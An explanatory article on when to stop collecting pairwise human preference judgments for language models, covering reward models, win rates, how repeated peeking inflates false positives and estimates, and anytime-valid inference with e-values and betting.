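# When to stop collecting human feedback, and how confident to be in the result

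## What is human feedback collected for, and what is a stopping rule?

In the development of AI language models, human feedback means people's judgments of what the models write. It is usually a pairwise comparison, in which a person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers collect comparisons for training and evaluation. In training, they fit a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to steer the language model. In evaluation, they find out which of two finished models people like better. Training now also relies on synthetic data, which developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants.

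Every comparison takes a person's time, and a large project can need more than a million. Whoever pays for them has good reason to watch the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. But the standard formulas for statistical certainty assume that the collector chose the number of comparisons before seeing any results.

### A single comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and which of them won.

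The rater did not have to write an ideal answer, which Liu and colleagues note is often much harder than choosing between two, or decide whether an answer deserved seven points or eight. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website, now called Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Avoiding scores mattered there because the researchers could not hold tens of thousands of voters to one grading scale. But one vote carries little information, since another rater might have chosen differently, and so might the same rater on another prompt. Conclusions therefore have to come from many votes together.

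### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

In training, comparisons serve to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the answer's score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Nobody ever observes a score directly, though. Raters supply only choices, and fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices depend on scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer *i* has score $r_i$ and answer *j* has score $r_j$, then

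$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and the formula gives the first answer a 60% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

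Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.51 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 0.91 if not. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's chat models, starts from this penalty and adds a term for how strongly the rater preferred the winner.

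The formula places all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters mostly prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

### Win rate and preference margin

Evaluation measures whole models, and single answers matter only as samples of what a model does. Suppose a developer has model A in service and a possible replacement, model B. For each judgment, the developer draws a prompt at random, gets an answer from each model, and shows both, unlabelled, to a rater. The win rate *p* is the probability that the rater prefers B's answer. The preference margin, δ = *p* − 1/2, measures how far the win rate is from indifference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) sets up the comparison this way and discards ties, so *p* refers only to judgments in which the rater had a preference.

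A win rate of 0.60, or a margin of 0.10, is an average over prompts and raters. B might be slightly better on every prompt, or clearly better on six prompts in ten and clearly worse on the rest. Real margins are often this small or smaller. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers in that study preferred the best model's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers warn against reading that figure as a measure of performance on real-world tasks.

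The Bradley–Terry formula applies to models as well as to answers, with one score per model. For two models, it adds nothing to the win rate, since any win rate between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in scores. It becomes useful with many models, because two that were never compared directly can be compared through opponents they have in common. Public leaderboards convert the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings. On the conventional chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 7 points, which was the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) on 22 November, means a win rate of about 0.51.

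### What a sample of fixed size guarantees

Suppose the developer's analyst decides beforehand to buy exactly 200 judgments, and B wins 120 of them, an observed win rate of 0.60. Could the models still be equally good?

To test whether the two models are equal, the analyst starts by assuming that they are. This assumption, *p* = 0.5, is the null hypothesis, and under it the 200 judgments behave like 200 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. In 200 tosses, a fair coin splits 120 to 80 or worse, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.006. This is how often equal models would produce a split at least this uneven, not the probability that the models are equal.

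The analyst also needs a threshold for declaring a winner. By convention, a p-value at or below α = 0.05 often counts as a difference. With 200 judgments, this requires a split of at least 115 to 85. Equal models produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. This is the procedure's false positive rate, the probability of declaring a difference when none exists. It is slightly below 5% because votes are whole numbers, and accepting a split of 114 to 86 would raise it above 5%. The threshold does not protect against missing a real difference. A split of 108 to 92 does not show that the models are equal, and Lee finds that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few judgments for the size of the difference.

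A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible win rates in place of a verdict. Writing $\hat p$ for the observed win rate and *n* for the number of judgments, the usual approximation is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which here runs from 0.53 to 0.67. The 95% refers to the method. If many analysts each bought 200 judgments and computed such an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true win rate. Statisticians call this proportion the coverage. Because *n* stands under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many judgments. The intervals that Arena prints beside its ratings shrink at roughly that pace: ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes, ±5 for one with 20,779, and ±3 for one with 84,375.

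All of these figures are calculated from the possible outcomes of exactly 200 independent judgments. They apply to an analyst who would have collected all 200 regardless of the first 50 results.

### Stopping rules

A more typical analyst buys the judgments in batches of 50 and checks after each batch whether the winner is clear. If B wins 60% of every batch, the p-value is 0.20 after 50 judgments, just under 0.06 after 100, and about 0.02 after 150. The last value is below the threshold, so the analyst stops, names B the winner and saves the cost of the fourth batch.

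This analyst has followed a stopping rule, which is a rule that uses only the data seen so far to decide whether to collect more. A stopping rule can also ignore the data, such as stopping at 200, or tossing a separate coin after each batch and stopping on heads. The judgments don't influence when collection ends in either case, so the fixed-sample calculations stay correct for whatever number results. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) gives an example of a rule that does depend on the data, which is to stop as soon as the gap between two observed averages exceeds a set threshold. The definition excludes any rule that needs future data. For example, nobody can follow the instruction to stop just before B's lead begins to shrink, because nobody can identify that moment until afterwards.

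The analyst's rule is to stop at the first p-value below 0.05. The analyst therefore tests the data several times, rather than once as with a fixed sample, so equally good models are more likely to look different by chance and the false positive rate rises above 5%.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three ways in which results can influence the study that produces them, and stopping is one of them. They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of an experimenter who draws repeatedly from several sources with unknown averages, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.

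- **Sampling:** past results decide which source the experimenter draws from next. In human feedback, this means which comparison a rater sees.
- **Stopping:** past results decide when collection ends.
- **Choosing:** the results decide which source the experimenter reports on afterwards, for instance the one with the highest average.

It helps to distinguish how a study samples, when it stops and which result it reports, because these distort averages in different directions. Shin and colleagues prove that sampling more often from whichever source is ahead tends to make an observed average lower than the true one. Stopping sooner when results are high, or reporting the source with the highest average, tends to make it higher. If a study does all three, the average it reports can be too high or too low.

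The analyst with models A and B does only the second, because every judgment compares the same two models on a random prompt and there is one result to report. Choosing would also be involved if the developer had ten versions of B and announced the one with the highest observed win rate. Suppose all ten are exactly as good as A, and each has its own fixed sample of 200 judgments against A. The highest of the ten observed win rates will average about 0.55, even though nobody stopped early and each sample was sound on its own.

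### How developers and platforms collect

Since the first large projects, developers have used the feedback they already had to shape what they collected next. Bai and colleagues retrained both their reward model and their language model about every week on fresh comparisons, then had crowdworkers compare the new language model's answers to produce the next set. Meta also collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all. Developers worked in batches because the language model's answers changed as it improved. The reward model had been trained on earlier answers, so its accuracy could fall quickly without comparisons that covered the new ones.

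*Llama 2* also records a decision to stop. Before collecting comparisons, Meta paid people to write example answers for the language model to imitate. It stopped at 27,540 examples because it had found that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. When the developers inspected 180 examples, the model's own answers often rivalled the handwritten ones, which suggested to them that the effort would be more useful for collecting comparisons. They found no similar stopping point for comparisons, because the reward model was still getting more accurate as data accumulated. Developers still collect feedback in batches. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chat models already in public use, labels each reward model with the date of the newest batch in its training data.

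Arena gathers votes continuously. It had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024, and 9,241,799 on 427 models by 22 November 2026. Past votes influence which models are paired, since Chiang and colleagues directed more votes to closely matched pairs. Companies can also choose among unreleased models by testing several variants on the site under codenames. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a variant's score joins the public leaderboard if the company releases it and it meets Arena's own requirements. If a company picks the variant with the best score, and the same votes supply its public rating, that rating will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best score among ten equal versions of B tends to be.

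The pool of votes changes too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models almost daily, and in May the site also began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into anonymous contests, and warned that scores might shift slightly. There is no final sample size at which the ratings become definitive. If a company checks every morning whether its model has taken first place and issues a press release on the day it does, it is applying a stopping rule to Arena's data, even though Arena keeps collecting votes.

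## What goes wrong if one stops when the results look good?

An analyst who tests after every batch of 50 judgments and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 risks two kinds of error. The analyst may name a winner when the models are equal, and the reported win rate tends to be inaccurate even when the winner really is better. A method can prevent the first error without preventing the second. Shin and colleagues simulated a sequential test that keeps its false positive rate at the intended level, and the averages at the time it stopped still exaggerated the difference between the two sources.

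### How peeking raises the false positive rate

Peeking means repeatedly applying a test designed for one fixed sample as the data grow, and stopping when it gives the wanted result. Suppose two models are exactly equal and the analyst looks twice, after 100 judgments and after 200. Each look alone has about a 5% chance of falsely showing a difference. The chance that at least one look does so is about 8%, not 10%, because the second look reuses the first 100 judgments. Out of a hundred such studies, about five would stop at the first look with a false positive, and another three would get one at the second.

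About two-thirds of the false positives at the first look would have disappeared by 200 judgments, because a lead that arose by chance tends to shrink as judgments accumulate. Fixing the sample at 200 gives those leads time to shrink before anyone tests them, whereas an analyst who peeks ends the study while they are still large.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how the false positive rate grows with the number of equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level:

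| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The first few looks cause much of the increase in false positives, and later ones add less because each shares most of its data with the look before. The figures assume normally distributed measurements. For the analyst with four batches of 50 votes, the false positive rate is about 10% rather than 13%, because whole-number thresholds make each test slightly stricter than 5%. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and got a rate of 37.6%, in line with Pocock's value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also finds inflated false positive rates in simulated survey experiments with a look after every ten respondents.

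If the analyst tests after every vote, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of votes. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates this chance exactly for yes-or-no outcomes. A blog post that reproduces the paper's table by simulation, Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), puts the false positive rate at about 10% within 20 outcomes, 17% within 50, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150. These rates are lower than Pocock's for the same number of looks because the earliest tests on votes cannot give a false positive. Even five votes out of five for B have a p-value of 0.0625, so the first possible false positive comes with the sixth vote.

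Medical researchers met this problem long before developers of language models did. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in a history of the subject, credit Klim McPherson with explaining it to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, where he warned that looking at the results ten times raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Four years later, Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators had set the number of patients beforehand in 34 of the trials, but they analysed results during 33 of the 40. Of the 38 investigators who said whether they had a rule for ending a trial early, 22 had none and six used repeated significance tests. A planned sample size is therefore weak evidence that nobody peeked at the results. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, add that published articles rarely mention peeking, sometimes because the scientist does not know that it matters,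 and that the data alone may not reveal it.

### Why unlimited peeking always finds a difference

The last row of Pocock's table gives a false positive rate of 100%. If two models are exactly equal and the analyst is willing to keep collecting feedback and testing the results forever, a false positive is certain.

To see why, let $W_n$ be B's wins minus A's wins after *n* votes. The test declares a difference when $z_n = W_n/\sqrt{n}$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Now let the analyst collect until there are 100 times as many votes. The new value is

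$$z_{100n} = 0.1\,z_n + \sqrt{0.99}\;z',$$

where $z'$ comes from the new votes alone. The old votes now contribute almost nothing, so the test has practically a fresh 5% chance of a false positive, whatever happened before. Another hundredfold increase brings another chance. The probability of escaping *k* of them is roughly $0.95^k$, which shrinks towards zero, and this ignores all the looks in between.

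The law of the iterated logarithm, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved for coin tosses in 1924, describes exactly how far the swings go. With probability 1,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{|W_n|}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}} = 1.$$

The statistic $|z_n|$ repeatedly comes back close to $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows without limit, so $|z_n|$ must eventually pass 1.96 and any stricter fixed threshold. But the growth is very slow. The expression equals about 1.97 at a thousand votes and 2.29 at a million, and reaches 3 only at about $10^{39}$. This is why almost half of all ties still have no false positive after a thousand looks. A false positive is certain only for a collector with no budget limit, and for everyone else the finite rows of the table matter more.

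Statisticians have long known about this problem. *p-Value Peeking and Estimating Extrema* (Balsubramani, 2020) traces the phrase "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion" to Francis Anscombe in 1954. Confidence intervals are affected too. In a tie, the true win rate is one half, but an analyst who stops as soon as the test shows a difference reports an interval that excludes it. If the analyst can keep collecting data indefinitely, this happens every time, so the coverage of the 95% interval falls to zero.

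Some analysts try to avoid false positives by stopping only if the p-value is below 0.05 and a sample-size calculator, given the difference observed so far, indicates that they already have enough data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a study of online experiments, simulated this rule with the calculator set to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The false positive rate was still more than twice the nominal 5% at 10,000 observations. The calculator adds no independent check because it uses the same observed difference as the p-value. For a test of one average, the two conditions together amount to a fixed z-statistic threshold of about 2.8 instead of 1.96, which makes false positives accumulate more slowly but doesn't prevent them.

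### Why early stopping inflates the estimate

Suppose now that the analyst wants only a number, B's win rate, and makes no claim about a winner. Shin and colleagues work through an extreme stopping rule, which is to collect until the first success. For two equal models, this means stopping at B's first win and reporting B's share of the votes so far. The possible reports are:

| Votes until B's first win | Share of studies | Reported win rate |
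|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.33 |
| 4 or more | 1/8 | 0.25 or less |

If the true win rate is 0.5 and one stops at the first win, the reported win rate is $\frac{1}{n}$ with probability $\frac{1}{2^n}$, where *n* is the number of votes collected. The average report is the sum of $\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}$ over all *n*, which is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The extra 0.19 comes from the stopping rule, since nobody has tampered with a vote. For a general win rate *p*, the average report is $p\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$, which is above *p* for every value between 0 and 1.

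The total number of wins contains no distortion. Let *N* be the number of votes at stopping and *S* the number that B won. The analyst decides whether to collect vote number *i* using only the votes before it, so that vote, if it happens, still goes to B with probability *p*. Adding up over all the votes that might happen gives Wald's identity,

$$E[S] = p\,E[N],$$

where *E* stands for the average over many repetitions of the study and $E[N]$ must be finite. A thousand studies that stop at B's first win produce exactly 1,000 wins in about 2,000 votes, so the pooled win rate is about 0.50, as it should be.

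The distortion enters when each study divides its own wins by its own votes. Write $\hat p = S/N$ for the reported win rate. The covariance of $\hat p$ and *N* measures whether high reports go with long studies (positive) or with short ones (negative). Since $\hat p N = S$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p,N) = E[S]-E[\hat p]\,E[N] = \bigl(p-E[\hat p]\bigr)E[N],$$

and rearranging gives

$$E[\hat p]-p = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p,N)}{E[N]}.$$

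The left side is the bias, the amount by which the average reported win rate differs from the true one. In the example, $E[S]$ is 1 and $E[N]$ is 2, so the covariance is 1 − 2 × 0.693 = −0.386 and the bias is 0.193. Studies with high win rates end early, but averaging over studies gives a result based on one vote the same weight as one based on ten. A developer who averages the win rates of many small experiments will therefore overestimate the true rate, but can avoid this bias by pooling all the votes.

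The bias shrinks when the stopping rule requires more evidence. If the analyst waits for B's 25th win, the average reported win rate for B is about 0.51 when the models are equal. But Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 theorem by Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe that stopping when an average first crosses any upper boundary biases that average upward, as long as the average is certain to cross it eventually.

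The analyst with four batches can stop in favour of either A or B. If the models are equal, the two kinds of stop balance out, and B's reported win rate averages 50% across all reports. But people usually pay attention to the reports with a winner. For the analyst to stop in B's favour after 50 votes, B must have won at least 33 of them, or 66%. The threshold falls to 61% after 100 votes, about 59% after 150, and 57.5% after 200, so every report that declares B the winner gives it a win rate of at least 57.5%. If B's true win rate is 55%, a stop in its favour at the first look overstates it by at least 11 percentage points.

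Stopping when the results look good also makes the rejected options look worse, on average, than they are. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* considers a company that tests several prototypes, stops testing each one when its average crosses an upper boundary, and drops those that have not crossed by the deadline. Averaged over all outcomes, each prototype's estimate is too high. But in the cases where a prototype is dropped, its estimate is on average too low, so it would be a mistake to infer from the overall bias that dropped prototypes are even worse than they looked.

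### When sampling, stopping and choosing act together

A developer with several candidate models may also use early votes to decide which candidate gets later votes. This is adaptive sampling, and it usually favours candidates that are doing well. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, every candidate's expected average after any fixed number of rounds is at or below its true value. First, a higher average must never make a candidate less likely to get the next vote. Second, when a candidate does not get the next vote, its results must not affect which other candidate does.

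Their smallest example, applied to language models, has two new versions, B₁ and B₂, each with a true win rate of 0.50 against A. Each gets one vote, and a third vote goes to whichever did better, or to B₁ if they tie. Each version's observed win rate then averages 0.4375. If B₁ wins its first vote, it always gets a second, which on average pulls its perfect record down towards one half. If it loses while B₂ wins, it gets no second vote and stays at zero. An extra vote is therefore more likely to correct a lucky start than an unlucky one. The covariance identity also applies here, with *N* now the number of votes a given version received. Higher averages go with more votes, so the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

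The size of the shortfall depends on the win rates. If B₂'s true rate is 0.60 instead, B₁'s observed rate is 0.075 too low and B₂'s is 0.06 too low, so the observed gap between them is also slightly wrong.

Choosing the best-scoring version to report raises the average reported win rate, and more so when there are more candidates. With 200 votes each, the best of ten equal versions would average about 0.55, and the best of a hundred about 0.59. In the example with three votes, the average report is 0.4375 for a version named in advance, but the same votes give 0.6875 if the developer always reports whichever version ends with the higher observed win rate. The effects of stopping and choosing can cancel. If the developer reports the higher figure in one randomly selected study out of four and a version named beforehand in the other three, the average report is exactly 0.50.

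Shin and colleagues give a general way to work out the direction. Imagine a table, filled in before the study, with every vote that each version would receive if asked for. Change one of a version's losses into a win and see what happens to the quantity

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}(\text{the developer reports this version})}{\text{number of votes it received}},$$

where the numerator is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If such a change can only raise this quantity or leave it alone, for every version, the reported average is too high or exactly right in expectation. If the change can only lower it or leave it alone, the average is too low or exactly right. Sampling that favours leaders adds votes to the denominator and lowers the quantity. Stopping sooner on good results reduces the denominator, and choosing the leader can turn the numerator from 0 to 1, so both of these raise it. When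 stopping and choosing act without adaptive sampling, their effects normally add up. When all three are present, the quantity may rise for some changes and fall for others, and then the theorem gives no answer.

The well-known lil'UCB algorithm looks for the best of several sources. It draws next from the source with the highest average plus an allowance for uncertainty, stops when one source has received a set multiple of all the others' draws combined, and reports that source. These rules bias the winner's average in different directions, but Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias is always upward, for any number of sources and any settings of the algorithm. When the eventual winner gets better results, its rivals get fewer draws, so the winner needs fewer draws to reach the required multiple. In their simulations with three sources, the bias was larger when the sources differed more,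 because the algorithm then stopped with less data.

This underlies their disagreement with Nie and colleagues. They accept the theorem but call the paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", because the proof covers only a source and a time that are both fixed in advance. Someone who knows only the title might treat an observed average as a cautious estimate. The objection is fair for human feedback. The theorem applies to a developer who collects votes until a set date and reports on a version named at the outset. But a developer who stops when one version pulls ahead and announces that version's win rate may well be overestimating it, and should expect worse results after release.

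More data can correct these errors, but a large total is not enough. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, prove that a reported average approaches the truth if the number of draws behind that particular average grows without limit. If a developer abandons a version after one very bad early result, millions of further votes on other versions will never correct its estimate. They also describe a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding, where the analyst looks back over the finished record and reports the average as it stood at some earlier moment, such as its peak. A company does this when it quotes its model's highest rating to date.

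### Stopping when the interval is narrow

A more careful analyst might ignore who is ahead and stop when the estimate is precise enough, for example when the ordinary 95% interval is no wider than ±0.10. This is nearly harmless with large samples. In *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, Nordin and Schultzberg (2024) prove that the coverage of the ordinary interval under this rule approaches 95% as the target width shrinks. They contrast this with stopping based on the estimated effect, which biases the estimate.

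For votes, however, the apparent precision depends on the observed win rate, because the ordinary interval gets its width from $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$. Lopsided results look less variable, so they satisfy a rule of stopping at ±0.10 sooner. Suppose B's true win rate is 0.90 and the analyst starts checking after ten votes. In about 35% of studies, B wins all ten. The formula then gives an interval of zero width at 1.00, so the analyst stops with an interval that misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate in about 64% of studies. Part of the shortfall comes from the ordinary formula, which is already poor for such lopsided rates. Even with a fixed sample of 35 votes, roughly what ±0.10 requires at this win rate, coverage is only about 87%.

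The problem almost disappears in close contests, because the rule requires between 93 and 97 votes for any observed win rate between 0.40 and 0.60, so the results barely affect when collection ends. The risk is greater when raters give scores on a scale. If the first ten scores happen to agree closely, the analyst underestimates how much raters vary, and therefore stops too soon and reports an interval that is too narrow.

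*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of the same problem in computer simulation, discusses how far to enlarge the preliminary sample to avoid such premature stops. A larger minimum helps with votes and with scores on a bounded scale. It may not be enough for quantities that are occasionally enormous, and *Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (2026) shows that coverage can fail for them even as the target width shrinks to zero. A simpler solution for votes is to fix the sample size before collecting any, which is possible because their variance can never exceed one quarter. By Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any win rate, 185 votes are enough for a 95% interval of ±0.10.

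## How can a conclusion hold at whatever moment one stops?

Peeking fails because the ordinary test statistic, watched for long enough, eventually passes any fixed threshold even when the two models are equal. Stopping at any moment requires a measure of evidence that, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is unlikely to become large at any point during collection if the models are equal.

### A bet on the next judgment

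Suppose the analyst starts with one imaginary unit of money and, before each judgment, bets that the rater will prefer B. The bet pays even odds, and the analyst always stakes the same fraction λ of the current capital. A win for B then multiplies the capital by 1 + λ, and a win for A multiplies it by 1 − λ. After *W* wins and *L* losses for B, the capital is

$$K = (1+\lambda)^W(1-\lambda)^L.$$

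If the models are tied, each judgment multiplies the capital on average by

$$\tfrac12(1+\lambda)+\tfrac12(1-\lambda)=1.$$

Whatever has happened so far, the expected capital after the next judgment equals the current capital. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If B is worse than A, the expected capital falls, so the bet also tests the broader hypothesis that B is no better than A.

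A gambler can still get lucky in a fair game. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often. For a gambler who starts with 1 and never goes into debt,

$$P\left(K_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right)\le \alpha,$$

where $K_n$ is the capital after *n* judgments.

To prove this, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α or after a fixed number of judgments *N*, whichever comes first. Quitting means staking nothing from then on, which is also a fair bet, so the expected final capital is still 1. Let *r* be the probability of reaching the target within *N* judgments. The final capital is at least 1/α in those cases and at least zero in all others, so its expected value is at least *r*/α. Therefore *r*/α ≤ 1, and *r* ≤ α. Since this bound is the same for every *N*, it also holds with no limit on the number of judgments.

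The ban on debt is essential because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be certain to come out ahead eventually. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) compares this strategy with sampling until a result is significant.

At α = 0.05, the analyst may check after every judgment for as long as the budget allows, and may declare B better as soon as the capital reaches 20. With λ = 0.2, the false positive rate for a tie is between 4.2% and 5%, even if collection never ends. It is slightly below 5% because the last win can push the capital past 20, to almost 24.

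### What 60 wins in 100 are worth

With λ = 0.2, 60 wins for B in 100 judgments give a capital of $1.2^{60}\times0.8^{40}$, or about 7.5. This is below 20, so the analyst cannot yet declare a winner. If 100 had been the planned sample size, the usual normal approximation would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.046, just below the 0.05 threshold, though the exact calculation gives 0.057. With 70 wins, the capital would be about 430, well above 20.

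For a record of 60 to 40, λ = 0.2 is the best constant stake and any other would have produced less than 7.5, so changing λ would not have made the 60 wins sufficient. The bet requires stronger evidence than a single-look test because it protects against false conclusions at every earlier and later look as well as this one.

In the table, an analyst buys batches of 50 comparisons, and B wins 60% of each batch. The last column shows the result of spreading the starting capital over all possible stakes, a method explained below.

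| Judgments | Wins for B | Exact fixed-sample p-value | Capital with λ = 0.2 | Capital spread over all stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.057 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 90 | 0.02 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 120 | 0.006 | 56 | 4.9 |

With λ = 0.2, the betting analyst can stop after 150 judgments, as would someone peeking at p-values. If the models were equally good, the peeking analyst would have a false positive rate of about 10% over four batches, while the betting analyst would stay within 5% over any number of them. But to stop that early, the betting analyst needed a good guess about λ before starting.

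### E-values, e-processes and anytime-valid p-values

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's capital after a planned number of judgments is an e-value. A value of 7.5 means that the bets multiplied the gambler's capital by 7.5 at odds that would be fair if the models were tied.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence, updated as data arrive, whose value at any stopping time is an e-value. The capital is an e-process because stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on.

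Some hypotheses need an e-process built from many betting games instead of one. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the models are practically tied, with B's win rate anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52. If the true rate were 0.52, the null hypothesis would be true, but a gambler who bet on B at even odds would still expect to profit. The analyst can instead imagine a separate game for each rate in the range, with odds that are fair at that rate, and report the smallest capital across the games. If the true rate is in the range, one of the games is fair, and the reported value never exceeds the capital in that game.

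Dividing 1 by the highest capital so far gives an anytime-valid p-value. If the models are tied, the probability that this p-value ever falls to α or below is at most α. If the capital after 100 judgments is 7.5 and has never been higher, the p-value is 0.13.

An analyst who reports an e-value must use the capital at the moment of stopping, because the highest capital so far is not an e-value. When the models are tied, an e-value can average at most 1. After one judgment with λ = 0.2 and a starting capital of 1, the highest capital so far is either 1.2 or 1, which averages 1.1.

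E-values also make it easy to continue a study that someone else has stopped. Suppose the first analyst runs out of funding after 100 judgments with a capital of 7.5, and a colleague finds this promising enough to pay for 50 more. If B wins 30 of them, the new bets multiply the capital by 2.7, taking it past 20. Multiplying is valid even though the second batch was collected only because the first looked good, but the second batch must consist of new judgments. If two analysts compute different e-values from the same judgments, they can average them, with weights fixed beforehand, but in general they cannot multiply them.

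### How to bet without knowing the margin

If the models are tied, every stake is safe. If B is better, the stake determines how quickly the evidence grows. Because gains multiply, the relevant quantity is the average logarithm of the growth factor,

$$p\ln(1+\lambda)+(1-p)\ln(1-\lambda),$$

which is largest at λ = 2*p* − 1, or twice the preference margin. The physicist John Kelly popularized this criterion in 1956. Maximizing the expected capital instead would be disastrous. With a win rate of 0.60, staking everything raises the expected capital by 20% per judgment, but the first win for A leaves the gambler with nothing to bet.

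At a win rate of 0.60 and λ = 0.2, the capital typically doubles about every 34 judgments. At 0.55, the same stake is too large: the average logarithm is very slightly negative, so the capital drifts down and the analyst may never detect a real advantage. A good stake depends on the margin, which the analyst doesn't know because the study is meant to measure it.

One solution is a mixture, which splits the starting unit among many imaginary gamblers, each with a different λ. Each plays a fair game, so their combined capital is fair too. Spreading the money evenly over all stakes from −1 to 1, where a negative stake is a bet on A, gives a total of

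$$\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{W}}$$

after *n* judgments, where $\binom{n}{W}$ is the number of orders in which *W* wins can occur. This mixture detects an advantage in either direction. With 70 wins in 100, it gives about 427, nearly as much as λ = 0.2. With 60 wins, it gives only 0.9, because most of the money went on margins much larger than the real one. An analyst who expected B to win between 50% and 70% of judgments could have spread the capital over those rates alone and would have had about 4.4.

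The other solution is to learn the stake during the study. Each bet may depend on all earlier judgments, as long as the analyst fixes it before seeing the next one. The proof of Ville's inequality still works, because it requires only that each new bet be fair given the past. A simple rule is to stake

$$\lambda_{n+1}=\frac{W-L}{n+2}$$

on B, with a negative value again meaning a bet on A. This rule produces exactly the same capital as the uniform mixture. The 2 in the denominator matters. Without it, a win for B in the first judgment would lead the analyst to stake everything on B in the second.

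To bet a fixed stake in both directions, the analyst can split the starting capital evenly between a bet on B and a bet on A, then add the results. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) splits the capital the same way, but its "hedged capital process" takes the larger result instead of the sum. With stakes of 0.2, 60 wins for B in 100 give about 3.7 by either method, compared with 7.5 for a bet on B alone, because the half bet on A is almost worthless by then.

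The analyst must choose the mixture or the betting rule before looking at the data, because choosing the best λ afterwards would invalidate the guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* uses an approximate e-process with a tuning parameter that plays a similar role to a planned sample size. The parameter makes the results most precise around a chosen number of respondents, and somewhat less precise if the study ends much earlier or later. In the paper's simulations of peeking, the false positive rate stayed below 5%, compared with about 35% for the ordinary test.

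### From bets to a range of win rates

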